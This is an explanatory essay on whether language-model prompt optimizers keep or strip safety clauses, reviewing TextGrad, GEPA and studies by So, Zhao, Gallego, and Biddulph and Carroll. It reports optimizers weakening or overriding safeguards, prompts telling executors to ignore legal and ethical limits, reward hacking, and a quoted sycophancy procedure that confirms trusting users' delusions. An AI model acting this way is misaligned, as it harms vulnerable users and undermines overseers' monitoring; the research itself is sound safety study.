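# Whether a language model's own safety training stops it from removing safety rules when it optimizes prompts

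## How a model rewrites prompts, and how its safety training could matter

Prompt optimization is a family of techniques for automatically improving a language model's instructions without changing the model itself. Companies that build products on language models steer them largely through a system prompt, which the model reads before every conversation and which sets out its job, its tone and what it must not do. Writing a good system prompt by hand takes many trials. Prompt optimizers use a language model to run these trials. It reads how the current instructions performed and drafts better ones.

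The procedure improves whatever score its user supplies, and the score usually measures how well the tasks get done. Some sentences in a prompt are there to stop the model from leaking an address or deleting the wrong file, and they may slightly reduce performance. Whether these sentences are kept depends partly on the model that does the rewriting. Most commercial models go through safety training, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests and act with caution. A model with that training might be reluctant to remove a safeguard from somebody else's prompt, but it might also remove one without noticing.

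### One round of the loop

Suppose that an online furniture shop runs its customer service on this invented prompt:

> You answer customers of an online furniture shop. Look up the order before you reply. Keep replies under 120 words. Before you change a delivery address, ask for the order number and the postcode on file.

The last sentence is there to stop a stranger who knows a customer's name from having her new armchair sent to his own house, though it doesn't mention theft. It is a safety clause, meaning an instruction in a prompt or a check in an agent's program intended to prevent harm rather than raise the task score.

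The executor model talks to customers under this prompt. It works through a batch of, say, four test tickets, and a metric gives one point for each fulfilled request. Suppose it scores two, because one customer got an answer about the wrong chair and another, who wanted her parcel sent to her office, gave up when she didn't have her order number. The optimizer model receives the prompt, the four transcripts and the scores, and is asked for a better prompt. It might reasonably add: "If the customer does not have the order number, the name on the order will do." The executor then runs the same four tickets under the new prompt. The acceptance gate, the rule that decides whether a proposed version replaces the current one, compares the total scores. If the new prompt scores three, it becomes the parent of the next proposal, which completes one generation.

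Every step was sensible, because the optimizer was repairing an observed failure. But the thief knows the name on the order, and none of the four tickets came from a thief, so the score could not reflect the change.

A greedy gate keeps any version that scores higher than its parent on the batch, with no test for chance, so it often accepts versions that scored higher by chance. If the old and new prompts are equally good, and each independently resolves any given ticket half the time, they tie on a batch of four with probability 70/256, or about 0.27. The new one wins in half of the remaining cases, or about 36 per cent of all batches. *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026), a study of how safeguards disappear from self-improving agents, gives the general form: a greedy gate accepts a version identical to its parent with probability (1 − π)/2, where π is the probability of a tie. An edit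 that does nothing therefore passes fairly often, and one that truly raises the score passes more often. Applying the gate round after round favours higher-scoring versions, and this effect is called selection pressure.

### TextGrad and GEPA

*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of the two optimizers that recur in the safety experiments. It is modeled on backpropagation, which trains a neural network by passing an error signal backwards from its output to its parameters. TextGrad's signal is prose. One call to a language model criticizes the executor's answer. Another call takes that criticism, the prompt and the answer, and explains how the prompt should change. A final call rewrites the prompt to incorporate the accumulated criticism.

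In Yuksekgonul and colleagues' prompt experiments, GPT-4o supplied the criticism used to improve prompts for the cheaper GPT-3.5. The process ran for twelve rounds with three training examples in each, and a new prompt took effect only if it did better on a separate validation set. Accuracy on a set of object-counting puzzles rose from 77.8 to 91.9 per cent. The validation check was part of that experiment, not of the update step. In the short program they print for prompt optimization, each rewrite replaces the last without a check. In a loop like that, only the optimizer model can keep a clause from being lost.

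*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the optimizer more information by recording each run's execution trace, which consists of the executor's reasoning, its tool calls and what the tools returned. A feedback function adds a score and, where it can, text explaining the score, such as a compiler's error message. The optimizer model uses all this to attribute successes and failures to particular instructions and propose a revised prompt. The method then tests the revised prompt on the same small batch of examples that led to the revision, and adds it to a pool of candidates if the average score improves.

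GEPA differs from methods that refine a single best prompt mainly by keeping a pool of candidates. Agrawal and colleagues found that single-prompt methods tend to get stuck. GEPA scores every candidate in the pool on a validation set. It keeps those that do best on at least one validation task, drops any that another candidate dominates, and draws the next parent at random, favouring candidates that lead on many tasks. When the budget runs out, it returns the candidate with the highest average score. A version that has lost its safety clause therefore doesn't necessarily displace the intact version from the pool. But GEPA chooses which version to return by task score alone, and the intact one may survive only as an ancestor.

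GEPA also makes prompts longer. For one question-answering system, it turned a single line naming the input and output fields into a long set of instructions, lessons and worked examples, organized under headings. Each added paragraph can introduce an instruction that conflicts with an earlier one.

### Deleting, weakening, overriding

In the furniture shop, deletion would remove the sentence about the postcode, and any comparison of the two texts would reveal it. Weakening keeps a clause but rewords it so that it prevents less harm. Accepting the name on the order in place of the number was a weakening, and so would be "ask for the order number if the request seems unusual". An optimizer can also override a clause by leaving its wording unchanged and adding an instruction elsewhere that works against it. For example, a tip in a paragraph about efficiency might tell the assistant to treat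 anyone who gives the customer's name as the account holder and to avoid further questions.

Overriding is the hardest to catch, because a check of the clause alone will pass it. So and colleagues ran GEPA three times on an agent whose notes held login details, some belonging to other people. All three final prompts kept the credential rules word for word, but in two of them the template for the notes had become an instruction to log in with the stored credentials whenever needed. The judge that compared the rules with the originals correctly marked every one intact, but it missed the new instruction.

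### What could protect the clause

Restraint here means a possible tendency of the optimizer model, attributed to its safety training, to keep, strengthen or add safety clauses, or to avoid writing harmful instructions. It could work through refusal. If helping thieves appeared to raise the score, the optimizer might decline to write "change the address for anyone who asks". Safety training teaches refusal most directly, but refusal depends on the optimizer recognizing harm in what it is about to write, and damaging text can look innocent. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's reward so that it searched for prompts that make a model fail at competition mathematics. It found a prompt that mixed trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins into the ordinary instructions, and GPT-5 Mini's accuracy fell from 76 to 10 per cent. Nothing in such a prompt would trigger a refusal. The experiment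 included no safety clause, so it doesn't measure restraint, but it does show a limit on what refusal alone could achieve.

Habit could also protect the clause. A model that has learned to write careful instructions may keep a verification step from one draft to the next because customer service prompts normally have one, without reasoning about theft. The optimizer might even add caution that nobody requested, such as a warning about account fraud. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) report evidence of this in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* They had GPT-4.1 improve a prompt for helpfulness on a stream of harmful requests, and after the first batch it began writing instructions to refuse them.

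Habit is the hardest of these explanations to establish. An optimizer that copies a safety clause faithfully through ten drafts may copy the rule about 120 words just as faithfully. Unless a transcript suggests that a sentence is causing failures, the easiest thing is to leave it alone, even for a model with no safety training. To conclude that the clause survived because of restraint, one would want evidence that the optimizer protects it better than a neutral sentence that hurts performance as much, or that a model without safety training protects it less. Few experiments include either comparison.

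### What could defeat the protection

The furniture prompt is four sentences long, but real ones run to pages, and people often want them shorter because every word costs money on each call. An optimizer that condenses "ask for the order number and the postcode on file" into "verify details where needed" has weakened the clause by accident. Some tools are built to shorten prompts. So and colleagues note that prompt compression drops low-utility instructions by design, and a clause that guards against a rare harm has low utility on nearly every batch.

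An optimizer can also fail to recognize that a clause is there for safety. The postcode question reads like routine data collection, so a model that would never write "let strangers redirect parcels" may still remove it as a tedious question that annoys customers. Something similar happened in a set of four runs in which So and colleagues restored the labelled safety text after every rewrite. One of the final prompts still gained a tip against "extra profile/account checks", though one of the original safeguards was to check whose account the agent had entered. We can't tell from the text whether the optimizer missed the purpose of the check or discounted it. Either way, restoring the labelled text did not stop the optimizer from adding a tip outside it.

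The remaining danger is a score that directly rewards a lack of caution. The shop's metric did so by accident on one ticket, but a metric that deducted a point for every question to the customer would do it on every ticket, repeatedly giving the optimizer evidence that the clause is a fault. The optimizer's restraint would then conflict with its assigned task, and it can fail. Zhao and colleagues replaced the helpfulness score with a score for harmful output while still telling GPT-4.1 to optimize for helpfulness. The resulting prompt told the executor to be helpful "regardless of legal, ethical, or safety considerations". Caleb Biddulph and Micah Carroll report a related result in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*. Under a reward for agreeing with trusting users, GEPA's optimizer wrote an explicit procedure for flattery into the system prompt.

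### The executor has its own caution

The executor model has usually had safety training as well, but it applies that training in a different situation. The executor has to answer the particular person who wants a parcel redirected, who may be a thief, while the optimizer only edits text about customers in general and is a step removed from any harm. This holds even when one model fills both roles, as GPT-4.1 did for Zhao and colleagues. Declining a suspicious request is a separate ability from noticing that a dull sentence in a long prompt guards against such requests, so a model that is good at the first may not be good at the second.

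The difference matters for interpreting experiments because a cautious executor can hide what an optimizer has removed. So and colleagues tested this on the retail part of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. They deleted the policy sentences on checking a customer's identity and on asking for confirmation before changing a record, separately and together. The executor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, changed by at most 0.05 in its success and violation rates, and without the confirmation sentence it still asked before all 136 changes it made. Part of the protection came from the software tools, which enforced the identity check themselves. Two stronger OpenAI models behaved the same way. If an optimizer had made those deletions, measuring harm with these executors would not have revealed them.

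Conversely, an optimizer can keep a safety clause that the executor ignores. In the login experiments, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 5.5 followed none of the four safeguards reliably. A high harm rate would then look like a failure of restraint by the optimizer, even if it had not changed the prompt. Judging the optimizer's restraint therefore requires reading the prompts it wrote as well as measuring harm after optimization.

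The executor, the model that runs the prompt, can also change. People often use a strong model to optimize prompts for a weaker one, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues recommend this because it costs less. Prompts optimized for one model can also be used with another. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts optimized on the small Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score across six tasks by 9 percentage points. If a prompt moves from a cautious model to a careless one, removing a safety rule that seemed unnecessary for the first could make the second less safe.

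### Two rates

Let *p* be the share of the optimizer's rewrites that delete, weaken or override a safety clause, and *a* the share of those damaging rewrites that the gate accepts. The probability that a given generation damages a clause is then *p* × *a*. If one rewrite in twenty does damage and the gate accepts two in five of those, the probability is 2 per cent per generation, and the chance that a clause has been damaged grows with each generation.

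The rewriting model's restraint affects *p*, but the gate sets *a*. A gate that only compares task scores has no safety training, although a metric that is itself a language model may have preferences shaped by safety training. In So and colleagues' GEPA runs, the gate accepted 7 of 45 rewrites of the credential rules (16 per cent) and 33 of all 181 proposals (18 per cent). Few of those 45 rewrites relaxed a check, so 16 per cent is not an estimate of *a*, but the similar rates suggest that the gate did not treat changes to these rules differently from other changes.

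The two rates are probably not independent. In the furniture shop, the ticket that led the optimizer to weaken the clause was one of the four on which the gate then tested the weaker version. GEPA also tests each revision on the batch that led to it. A rewrite that responds to a visible failure is more likely to gain on that batch than a random edit is, so an experiment that plants random deletions and counts acceptances could understate *a* for the damage an optimizer would do on its own. Such an experiment also fixes *p* by design, so it can't measure the optimizer's restraint. Experiments that let the optimizer write freely do give evidence about *p*, provided someone examines the rejected proposals as well as the accepted ones.

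## GPT-4.1 optimizing for helpfulness adds safety rules, until the metric changes

One way to learn about *p*, the share of rewrites that damage a safety clause, is to let an optimizer write freely and read what it produces. Zhao and colleagues did this with GPT-4.1, starting from the prompt "You are a helpful assistant.", which contains no task, format or safeguard. Any caution in the later prompts therefore came from the optimizer. The design can show whether a model adds safety rules that nobody requested, but it can show much less about whether a model keeps a rule that somebody else wrote.

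### Fifty rewrites of a one-line prompt

Zhao and colleagues used the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 as both optimizer and executor. They took the requests from HarmBench, a public collection of requests that a safe model ought to refuse, such as one for the synthesis steps of a potent opioid. They randomly assigned 100 requests to optimization and held back 300 for measurement. At each of 50 steps, the optimizer saw ten requests with the executor's answers and their scores, then used TextGrad to rewrite the prompt. It went through the 100 requests five times in total.

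TextGrad's basic update has no acceptance gate, and Zhao and colleagues don't describe one, so *a*, the share of damaging rewrites that get through, was apparently 1. The score could affect the prompt only through the optimizer that read it.

Their measure of harm is the attack success rate, the share of the 300 held-back requests that the executor answers harmfully. A classifier built for HarmBench, helped by some fixed rules, gives each answer a yes or a no. GPT-4.1 began at 0.07, or about 21 harmful answers in 300. Zhao and colleagues then summarize a whole run by its worst step:

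ΔASR = max(ASR₁, …, ASR_T) − ASR₀

ASR₀ is the rate under the starting prompt, ASR_t is the rate after step *t*, and *T* is the number of steps. ΔASR uses the maximum ASR_t because there is no agreed number of steps to run, and a user might stop at any of them. ΔASR is therefore negative only if every one of the fifty prompts was safer than the one-line original. A single bad prompt can make it high, so a high value doesn't show how safe the typical or final prompt was.

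They also report the share of steps at which attack success rose from the previous step, but this differs little between the runs. It was 0.49 in the run that stayed safe and 0.59 in the worst one. Any rate that fluctuates around a constant level will rise about half the time.

### The same optimizer under other scores

In the basic run, the score was the helpfulness output of a reward model, a model trained to predict how people would rate an answer. Attack success never rose above 0.05. The optimizer wrote refusal rules after the first batch, and no later rewrite brought the rate back up to its starting level. In the October 2025 version, Zhao and colleagues concluded without hedging that the model had optimized for safety as well, although they had asked only for helpfulness. In the 2026 conference version, they wrote that it "may implicitly incorporate safety considerations".

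The softer wording fits their other results better. They ran the loop again with different scores, and attack success rose every time. The table shows six of these runs. Its last two columns give the score the optimizer used, on each scorer's own scale.

| Score given to the optimizer | Method and model | Attack success at start | Attack success at worst step | Score at start | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
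| Helpfulness | TextGrad, GPT-4.1 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Helpfulness, rated separately from harm | TextGrad, GPT-4.1 | 0.08 | 0.24 | −1.67 | 3.68 |
| Correctness | TextGrad, GPT-4.1 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Harmfulness | TextGrad, GPT-4.1 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Harmfulness | Trace, GPT-4.1 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Harmfulness | TextGrad, GPT-5.1 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

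The two GPT-4.1 runs that peaked at 0.24 and 0.27 should worry ordinary users of these tools, because a company could choose a correctness score in good faith. With that score, about 81 of the 300 harmful requests got a harmful answer at the run's worst step, up from about 24 at the start.

When the metric was the harm score but the instruction still asked for helpfulness, attack success peaked at 0.54 with TextGrad. It reached 0.53 with Trace, an optimizer that treats the whole generation process as a chain of decisions and uses feedback on that chain to refine the prompt, so the effect doesn't depend on TextGrad. With GPT-5.1 in both roles, attack success started much lower and peaked lower, but it still rose.

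The mean harm scores were much lower than these peaks. Under TextGrad the mean was 0.18, a third of the peak, and under Trace it was 0.08, the same as the starting score. Zhao and colleagues don't say what the mean covers. If it covers the steps of the run, as seems likely, then most of the prompts Trace produced were about as safe as the original and a few were much less safe. The worst-step measure is reasonable, because anyone who stopped on one of the unsafe prompts would have deployed it, but the optimizer did not settle at 0.53.

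### What the helpfulness score may have rewarded

Safety training may have led GPT-4.1 to add the rules in the basic run. Zhao and colleagues raise another possible explanation, which is that refusals may have received high helpfulness scores and the optimizer was only following that feedback.

The scorer's history gives this some support. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) presents the method behind it. The model predicts ratings for five attributes from HelpSteer2, a public set of rated answers: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Harmlessness isn't among them, but Dorka built the model on a reward model from the company Skywork, whose training did cover safety. For an earlier version of that reward model, Skywork (2024) added preference pairs from WildGuard, a safety dataset, and found that they improved its safety results.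 Skywork reports that the version Dorka used scores 93.0 on the safety part of RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two answers. The scorer's helpfulness rating could easily include a preference for refusing.

This explanation has a problem, because the correctness score comes from the same network. If the preference for refusing had spread evenly across all five attributes, optimizing for correctness should have protected the prompt too, and it didn't. Perhaps the preference spread unevenly, since a rater asked about helpfulness may well mark down an answer that helps someone make a bomb, while a rater asked about correctness has no particular reason to. Zhao and colleagues didn't check this directly, though they could easily have done so by scoring a refusal and a full answer to the same HarmBench request.

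The score in the table's second row comes from the Beaver project at Peking University. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) had crowdworkers rank pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. In their example, a user asks how to become a serial killer, and an answer that starts to lay out a plan ranks above a polite refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. They then trained one model on each ranking. Zhao and colleagues used only the helpfulness model, which PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Reward Model* describes as meant to make the Beaver assistant more helpful, and left out the harm model. So in this run the optimizer was working with a score that tends to fall when the executor refuses, and attack success rose to 0.24.

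Zhao and colleagues' scores also slightly favour the rival explanation, that the scorer gave refusals higher scores. In the basic run, mean helpfulness rose from 0.55 to 0.61 while the executor refused more often. It should have fallen if the scorer lowered scores for refusals. When they kept the same scorer but corrupted the feedback reaching the optimizer, attack success peaked at 0.30 and mean helpfulness was lower, at 0.57. Lower helpfulness alongside more harm fits a scorer that favoured refusals, but the gap is only 0.04 between single runs, so it is weak evidence.

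Zhao and colleagues conclude that the optimizer tends to pick up whatever safety signal the metric contains, and that the prompt becomes more vulnerable when there is none. By their account, the model's own safety training has little effect.

### What ten answers could teach

The timing doesn't fit that account very well. The optimizer turned to safety after its first batch of ten answers. If each answer has a 0.07 chance of being harmful, the probability that none of the ten is harmful is 0.93¹⁰, or about 0.48. So roughly half the time, the batch would have had no harmful answer to compare a refusal with, and in most of the remaining cases it would have had only one. The optimizer could hardly have learned from so few scores that refusing raises the score. It might have learned that a well-explained refusal scores better than a curt one, but it would still have had to decide to focus on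 improving refusals.

Something other than the score must have supplied most of the idea of adding safety rules. The obvious candidate is GPT-4.1's safety training, since the model had just read ten openly harmful requests that any safety-trained model would recognize. But the optimizer might also have copied the executor, which refused most of the requests in the batch. Even an optimizer without safety training of its own might have taken refusal as the established way of doing the job and written it down as a rule. In that case, the executor's safety training would be responsible. Zhao and colleagues used one model for both roles, so their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

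The most likely explanation seems to be that GPT-4.1 readily proposes safety rules when it sees harmful requests, but the scores it then receives influence whether it keeps proposing them. Nothing in the feedback from the helpfulness score counted against the safety rules. Some of the feedback from the correctness and Beaver scores did, and over fifty steps the optimizer followed it, at least for a time. If that is right, how often an optimizer writes damaging rewrites depends on the score as well as the model, even when no gate selects among the drafts, because the optimizer sees the score before it writes.

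Two further runs would do much to show whether safety training led the optimizer to add refusal rules. The first would replace the optimizer with a model without safety training and keep the executor and the helpfulness score the same. If that model also wrote refusal rules after the first batch, the optimizer's safety training would not be the cause. The second would use a score that treats refusals and harmful answers exactly alike, so any caution in the prompt would have to come from the optimizer or from what it copied. The prompts from the first few steps of the correctness and Beaver runs would also help. If they also began with safety rules and lost them later, the mixed explanation would look much stronger.

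The Beaver score favours a compliant answer over a refusal, yet attack success under it peaked at less than half the level it reached under the harm score. GPT-4.1 may have held back as optimizer, or the Beaver score, which also rewards completeness and good structure, may have given it many other things to improve. The executor's own refusals make the comparison harder to interpret. Even at the worst step of the harm-score run, 46 per cent of the requests did not get a harmful answer, although the prompt by then instructed the executor to comply with everything.

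### Rules that came back under a harm score

Zhao and colleagues print the prompt from the harm-score run after each of the five passes through the training requests. These prompts are the paper's best evidence on whether GPT-4.1 resists pressure to remove safety rules, and they don't become steadily less safe.

After one pass, the prompt told the executor to set aside law, ethics and safety "unless the evaluation metric itself explicitly penalizes such output". GPT-4.1 had been told to pursue helpfulness but had worked out from the scores that the metric rewarded something else. It then wrote the metric into the prompt as the authority on what to refuse, much as Biddulph and Carroll's optimizer wrote flattery into the prompt.

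After two passes, some of the caution was back. The prompt still pushed for as much technical detail as possible, but it now included instructions for refusing a request for a chemical weapon, naming the treaty or law involved, and offering a safe alternative. It also told the executor not to argue for claims that authoritative sources reject. After three passes, the refusals were gone again, except for misinformation, and the prompt told the executor to override any that came from its own training. After four passes, a short list of forbidden content reappeared, including child sexual abuse material, incitement to violence and human trafficking. The fifth pass kept the list, but the prompt now told the executor to leave out the disclaimers that the previous version had allowed.

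The refusals may have returned for reasons other than restraint, even though nobody asked for them and the score rewarded harm. The executor kept refusing many of the requests, and the optimizer, working from ten transcripts, may have described those refusals as policy. The prompts are also very long by this stage, and a model that rewrites thousands of words at each step may add stock phrases about legality without considering them.

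The study comes closest to testing removal between the second and third snapshots, when the rules disappeared. GPT-4.1 had written those rules itself at most twenty steps earlier. Because the snapshots are ten steps apart, they don't show whether the rules disappeared in one rewrite or gradually over several. The score was also about as unfavorable to safety rules as a score can be, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen under a score for resolved tickets or correct answers.

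### How far the result reaches

GPT-4.1's starting prompt had no safety clause for it to overlook, and the requests it read were so plainly harmful that it didn't need to infer the risk. A model could pass this test every time and still remove the furniture shop's postcode check while tidying up a prompt.

Ordinary task data, such as the shop's test tickets, rarely contains openly harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues report no run on ordinary requests with honest feedback, so it is unknown whether GPT-4.1 would have written any safety rules without seeing harmful requests. Their harm measure, HarmBench, counts harmful text, so it misses damage an agent does without writing any, for example by changing a delivery address.

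Each number in the table comes from one run. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and cite the cost of repeating full optimization runs. They had the model pick its most probable output at each point, which reduces randomness but doesn't show how much a second run might differ. The gap between 0.05 and 0.24 is probably too wide to be chance, but the gap between 0.24 and 0.27 could easily be. GPT-5.1 appears only in the harm-score run, so the claim that an optimizer adds safety rules unasked is based on one run of one model.

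### Safety rules on request

Optimizers can write good safety rules from very little information when somebody asks for them. In the 2026 workshop paper *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego had a model plan through small grid puzzles and office scenarios while a hidden score measured what the designer cared about. After each round of three or five attempts, the same model read the results and rewrote a list of at most ten rules, and only that list carried over to the next round. The list started as "Navigate to the target efficiently." The only safety information was a warning that a particular step had been dangerous, without a reason.

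In one puzzle, the quickest route to the goal requires pushing a box into a corner, where it can't be retrieved. This shortcut earns a visible reward of 45 but a hidden score of 35, while a detour that spares the box earns 43 on both. After one round of warnings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that entering the box's cell from the north was dangerous and that entering it from the west was safe. By the third round, its median run drew no warnings in any of the five puzzles, although in one of them its hidden score was only 25, against 41 for the safe route. In all five office scenarios, both Claude and Gemini 3 Flash finished with no warnings.

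Gallego then tested Claude with unreliable warnings, giving each harmless step in the puzzles up to a 50 per cent chance of setting off a false alarm. At the highest rate, the hidden score fell by 15 per cent on average, with losses ranging from zero in two puzzles to 59 per cent in another. Gallego had helped the model somewhat by telling it that the warnings might be noisy. He didn't test missed warnings, which he expects to be a harder problem because the model has nothing to reason from when a danger never triggers a warning.

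The reflection prompt asked the model which actions had led to warnings and told it to update its rules to avoid dangerous ones, so the safety rules it wrote are not evidence of restraint. GPT-4.1 in the basic run received no such request. The comparison suggests that an inability to write safety rules was not the obstacle in Zhao and colleagues' harm-score runs. A model can turn a faint safety signal into a usable rule within a round or two, but their optimizer had a signal pointing away from safety.

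Gallego's control runs come closer to testing whether the model restrains itself. He kept the same loop but withheld the warnings, so the model learned only from the visible reward. In a boat race puzzle, Claude first took the safe route and got a hidden score of 20, but after two rounds of reflection its score was −10. Gallego concludes that reflecting on reward alone makes agents less safe. But these runs kept the reflection prompt's questions about danger and reported "No safety warnings" after every attempt, including the dangerous ones. An optimizer given no safety feedback, instead of false reassurance, might have done better.

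One of the office scenarios had the opposite result. The agent handles support tickets, and closing a ticket earns three visible points while properly resolving it earns one. With a fixed prompt, both models closed all fifty tickets in a round. Gemini still did so after reflecting on the reward. Claude, with the same false reassurance, rewrote its rules and closed a median of 16, and its visible reward fell from 30 to 14, although nobody had marked the behavior it avoided as wrong. That could be restraint in the optimizer, or it could be an effect of repeated questions in the prompt about which actions were dangerous. Gallego ran each condition three times and did not try to distinguish between these explanations.

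## An optimizer rewarded for flattering trusting users writes the harmful instruction down

In Gallego's ticket scenario, Claude gave up more than half of its visible reward to avoid a behavior that nobody had marked as wrong, possibly out of restraint. Biddulph and Carroll ran GEPA in three environments designed to reward misbehavior, and the optimizer followed the reward. In one, it wrote a system prompt instructing the executor to confirm the delusions of people who trust AI.

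Biddulph and Carroll were studying reward hacking, not whether safety training restrains an optimizer. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing what the designers wanted. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights towards whatever earned reward, which sometimes teaches the model such exploits, and nobody can identify them by inspecting the weights. The usual remedy is to monitor the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. But some models answer without writing any, and a choice simple enough to make in one step may not appear in the reasoning. GEPA can change behavior only by changing the words of the prompt, so Biddulph and Carroll expected its optimizer to write any exploit it found in plain English.

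The method therefore depends on the optimizer writing the exploit down. If it had refused, the prompts would have revealed nothing about the flaw in the reward.

### Three rewards with a flaw built in

The simplest environment uses MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Biddulph and Carroll adapted an earlier experiment from Anthropic and gave half of the questions a hint that points to a wrong answer. In one version, the hint is a fake Python script that appears to grade the response. The reward goes to the hinted answer on questions with a hint and to the correct answer on the rest.

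Suppose each question is worth one point and the executor knows every answer. If it answers honestly, it gets every question right but earns half the points, while if it follows the hints, it earns all the points but gets half the questions right. The points are the proxy reward, which the optimizer works to increase, and the correct answers are the true reward, which the designers want.

In the second environment, Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users bring the executor incorrect or speculative ideas. The executor also receives "memories" of each user's past conversations, which show whether the user has followed AI advice uncritically or been skeptical. Agreeing with the trusting users earns reward, so the executor has an incentive to identify them and mislead only them. Biddulph and Carroll meant this to resemble training on user feedback, which can teach a model to flatter.

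In the third environment, Word Chain, the executor links words through familiar phrases, as in ROCK, ROLL, DICE, and then criticizes its own chain. The language model that grades the links also reads the criticism. An executor that points out a weak link may lose the credit for that link, so the reward favours one that says every link is sound.

### The sycophancy prompt

The optimizer's prompt for Targeted Sycophancy begins with an instruction to write authoritative commentary that changes entirely with the user's history of trust or skepticism. The first step is titled "Determine the Reality (via `memory`)". A user who consults doctors, lawyers or union representatives, or who cross-checks facts, counts as a Skeptic, and the executor must treat a Skeptic's suspicion as a delusion, a stress reaction or a cognitive error. A user who acts on advice without review, or who rejects outside consultation,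 counts as a Believer, whose suspicion is "objectively true and supported by hidden knowledge or advanced tech".

The rest of the prompt turns this rule into a template. The executor greets the user by name with an expression of sympathy, states its stance in the second paragraph, and supports it with jargon for three to five short paragraphs. It then gives advice that should "sound professional but align with the chosen reality". In the optimizer's sample answers, the skeptic reads that there is no evidence that the tiles are tracking anyone, that brains tend to find patterns in noise, and that a mental health professional could help. The believer reads that industrial surveillance is a documented reality, gets a recommendation for signal-blocking pouches, and is finally told, "You are not paranoid; your awareness is your defense."

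That answer is especially harmful to someone who thinks hidden devices are following them and has stopped asking other people about it. The optimizer made no exception for users who seem unwell. The harm was also hard to miss, unlike the purpose of the furniture shop's postcode question, because the optimizer labelled the believer's version of events "Conspiracy/Magic" and listed "blind trust" among the signs of a believer.

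The optimizer avoided explicitly telling the executor to lie to trusting users. It wrote instead that reality differs between the two groups and that the executor must determine which reality applies. This wording is more likely a way to make the executor sound convinced than a sign of restraint, and the user gets the same false answer either way.

The prompt's one responsible instruction is to advise skeptical users to seek professional help. Biddulph and Carroll trace it to the reward function, which required answers to those users to "suggest talking to a human", so it came from the same source as the flattery. GPT-4.1's refusal rules in Zhao and colleagues' runs appeared or disappeared depending on the metric, so they may also have been a product of what was rewarded. A cautious line in an optimized prompt is weak evidence of the optimizer's own restraint unless the reward is known not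 to have encouraged it.

### What the optimizer had to go on

The optimizer could see GEPA's usual record of responses and scores, so it didn't need anyone to explain the flaw. If two users have much the same worry and the same reassuring answer scores well with one and badly with the other, the difference between their memories is an obvious place to look. The prompt also refers to maximizing reward, so the optimizer was openly writing to get a high score.

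Biddulph and Carroll's post doesn't name the optimizer model. It very probably had safety training, since almost every language model capable of this job has, but models differ a good deal in how readily they refuse.

In some runs, Biddulph and Carroll also showed the optimizer examples of behavior from a "teacher" model, which they had trained on the same task with reinforcement learning. GEPA reached higher rewards with these examples, even when the examples left out the teacher's chain of thought. The sycophancy prompt probably comes from such a run, because in it the optimizer tells the executor to match the "Expert" performance and describes the Expert's style in detail, including the bold type at the start of most paragraphs.

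If so, the optimizer was describing what an expert already did rather than inventing a way to mislead gullible people. It may have assumed that somebody had approved the expert's answers. A model could well be less restrained when it is given harmful behavior as an example to copy. In that case, the sycophancy prompt would overstate how readily the optimizer would have written the rule on its own. Comparing the drafts from runs with and without a teacher would help to settle this.

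The teacher may also help explain why GEPA earned less reward than reinforcement learning. In two of the three environments, no optimized prompt earned as much as reinforcement learning did. By contrast, Agrawal and colleagues had found that GEPA beat GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, by an average of 6 per cent on six more ordinary tasks. Biddulph and Carroll suggest that GEPA fell short because some strategies are hard to express in words, and because it makes a few large changes while reinforcement learning makes many small ones.

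The optimizer may also have fallen short because it avoided the most effective harmful wording, but the teacher's examples make this less likely to be the main reason. They partly closed the gap, and examples should help an optimizer that hasn't found the strategy more than one that is reluctant to write it down. The examples may have reduced reluctance too, so this evidence isn't decisive.

### Written rules and unwritten ones

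Biddulph and Carroll compared prompted and trained models over a range of exploitation rates, because a model that rarely exploits the reward gives little to detect. They checked whether the prompts GEPA optimized described the exploit, and whether models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned it in their chain of thought. Prompts that caused frequent exploitation described the exploit in a clear majority of cases, while trained models that exploited the reward at similar rates mentioned it less consistently. This held in all three environments.

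In Targeted Sycophancy, the trained models only sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they didn't believe what they were telling the user, and they very rarely mentioned treating users differently according to how trusting they were. The optimized prompt, by contrast, contains the whole procedure, including the signs that identify each kind of user, so somebody can read it before the executor talks to anyone.

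The comparison favours prompts, because Biddulph and Carroll chose environments where a model can exploit the reward without reasoning about it. They note that exploits in coding tasks usually show up in the chain of thought, since they take planning. The advantage of a written rule would probably be smaller in such tasks.

An optimized prompt also shows only what the optimizer needed to change. In an early version of Word Chain, the user prompt asked the executor to assess each phrase "with a ruthlessly critical eye", but the executor often wrote no criticism, even before optimization. The reward already favoured this, so the optimizer had no reason to add an instruction for it. Someone could have checked a prompt from the early version section by section, found nothing wrong, and deployed a system that hid its flaws. Biddulph and Carroll fixed this by demanding as many reasons as possible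 why each phrase might be invalid.

People can read a prompt and still not know its effect. Biddulph and Carroll never saw a completely uninterpretable prompt from GEPA. But Agrawal and colleagues' prompt about honey and the Nile was also readable, and no reader would have guessed that it ruins a model's performance on mathematics. The sycophancy exploit was legible partly because people already describe that kind of strategy in words.

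### Cutting the exploit out

Because the exploit is written in the prompt, an editor can delete it. Biddulph and Carroll call this sanitizing the prompt. They had a language model remove only the instructions that described the exploit. The exploitation rate generally fell, the proxy reward fell too, and the true reward rose. The imaginary executor that knows every MMLU answer shows why the two rewards move in opposite directions. Without the rule about hints, its proxy reward falls from all the points to half of them, while its accuracy rises from half the questions to all of them.

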